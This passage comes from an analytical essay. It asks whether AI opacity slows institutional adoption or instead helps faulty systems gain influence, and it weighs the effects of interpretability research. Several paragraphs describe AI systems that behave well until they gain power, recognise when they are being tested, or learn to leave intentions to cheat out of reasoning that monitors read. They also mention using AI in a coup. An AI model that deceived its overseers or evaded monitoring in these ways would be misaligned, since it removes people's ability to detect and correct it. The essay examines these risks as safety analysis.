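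The hospital evidence counts against the claim that opacity slows adoption. Epic's first sepsis model spread to hundreds of hospitals before independent researchers had shown that it worked, and most AI devices reach the American market without a randomised trial. Organisations often want evidence of good performance, but they accept weak evidence.

Good behaviour in minor tasks is also a poor test for deception. A long run of correct results is good evidence only if later cases resemble the earlier ones. A deceptive system would behave well in minor tasks because it had not yet gained much power, so its record would be little evidence of what it would do later. Anthropic acknowledges a version of this problem in the limitations of its assessment, where it says that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

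Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that OpenAI's pause in 2026 shows gradual deployment working. Limited staff use exposed the model's failures, and the company stopped to deal with them. But the model had not successfully hidden those failures. A speculative risk may also still be large. A 2% chance of an asteroid strike was enough reason for astronomers to keep measuring, and opacity makes the equivalent measurements of an AI system much harder.

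### How opacity can increase a system's influence

Opacity can help a bad system gain and keep power by hiding its faults. If the pneumonia researchers had built only the neural network, they might have given it to hospitals without finding the false rule about asthma.

Opacity can also spread responsibility. When an insurer's prediction tool is wrong, the manager can point to the tool, the vendor can say it only offers guidance, and the patient may not learn enough to blame either. This makes a harmful system safer for its owners to keep. In Christiano's first scenario, the same confusion would mean that nobody was clearly to blame when the figures improved at the expense of what they were meant to measure.

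Opacity can also encourage uncritical acceptance. Some of the radiologists described earlier found it harder to reject advice when they could not see the reasoning behind it. Language models can have the same effect when they give plausible reasons that may not reflect how they reached their answers.

To know whether opacity is protective on balance, one has to compare these effects with the reluctance it causes. Suppose opacity multiplies the influence of each system in use by *R*, and multiplies the share of faulty systems that get past an institution's checks by *H*. The influence of faulty systems then changes by a factor of *R* × *H*, so opacity reduces it only if:

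*H* < 1/*R*

In the middle case of the hospital estimate, *R* was 0.93, so opacity does more good than harm only if *H* is below about 1.08. In the pessimistic case, *R* was 0.63 and the limit is about 1.59. If 10% of faulty transparent systems would pass the checks, opacity does more harm than good when more than about 11% of faulty opaque systems pass in the middle case, or about 16% in the pessimistic case.

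Nobody has measured *H*, and the hospital evidence on it is mixed. Clinicians who were shown which parts of the X-ray a biased model relied on still followed its bad advice, and administrators who reportedly had access to the formula of Epic's first sepsis model did not stop it from spreading. These cases suggest that *H* may be close to 1, but the pneumonia project suggests that it can be much higher when someone with medical knowledge reads the model carefully. Because reluctance reduces influence so little, opacity would be dangerous on balance even if it hid only a few faults.

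### Whether interpretability would speed deployment

If opacity slows the use of AI, learning to understand AI should speed it up. In the hospital estimate, removing opacity would raise a tool's influence by about 8% in the middle case and 59% in the pessimistic one. Amodei hopes to sell to institutions that opacity now holds back. Research intended to make AI safer could therefore also help institutions hand over power to AI sooner.

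How much safety they would get in return depends on what the research can do. If a method finds a hidden loyalty or a false medical rule, the developer has a reason to delay or repair that system. But if it only produces convincing explanations, it may make people more willing to use the system without making it safer.

The effects of better interpretability also differ between threat models. An attack that needs nobody's permission would gain little from greater public trust in AI, so better interpretability is mostly a benefit in that case. A group planning a coup could use interpretability methods to confirm that its AI was loyal, but auditors could use them to expose the plot. Institutions that willingly hand over power to AI would do so faster, but they would also be more likely to notice that a system was pursuing the wrong goal.

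The trade-off may be sharpest inside AI companies. If interpretability could show that a model was aligned, managers would have good reason to give it more access and less supervision. That would be an improvement if the finding were correct, but a mistaken finding would do much more harm than it would today.

Some methods improve safety without doing much to speed adoption. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI tests how easily it can monitor a model. A model that writes out its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't. The tests help the company detect misbehaviour but don't give a doctor a better explanation of a diagnosis. If developers keep training a model until the monitor stops finding bad intentions, the model may only have learned to leave them out of its written reasoning. Managers may then trust the model more just as they become less able to check it.
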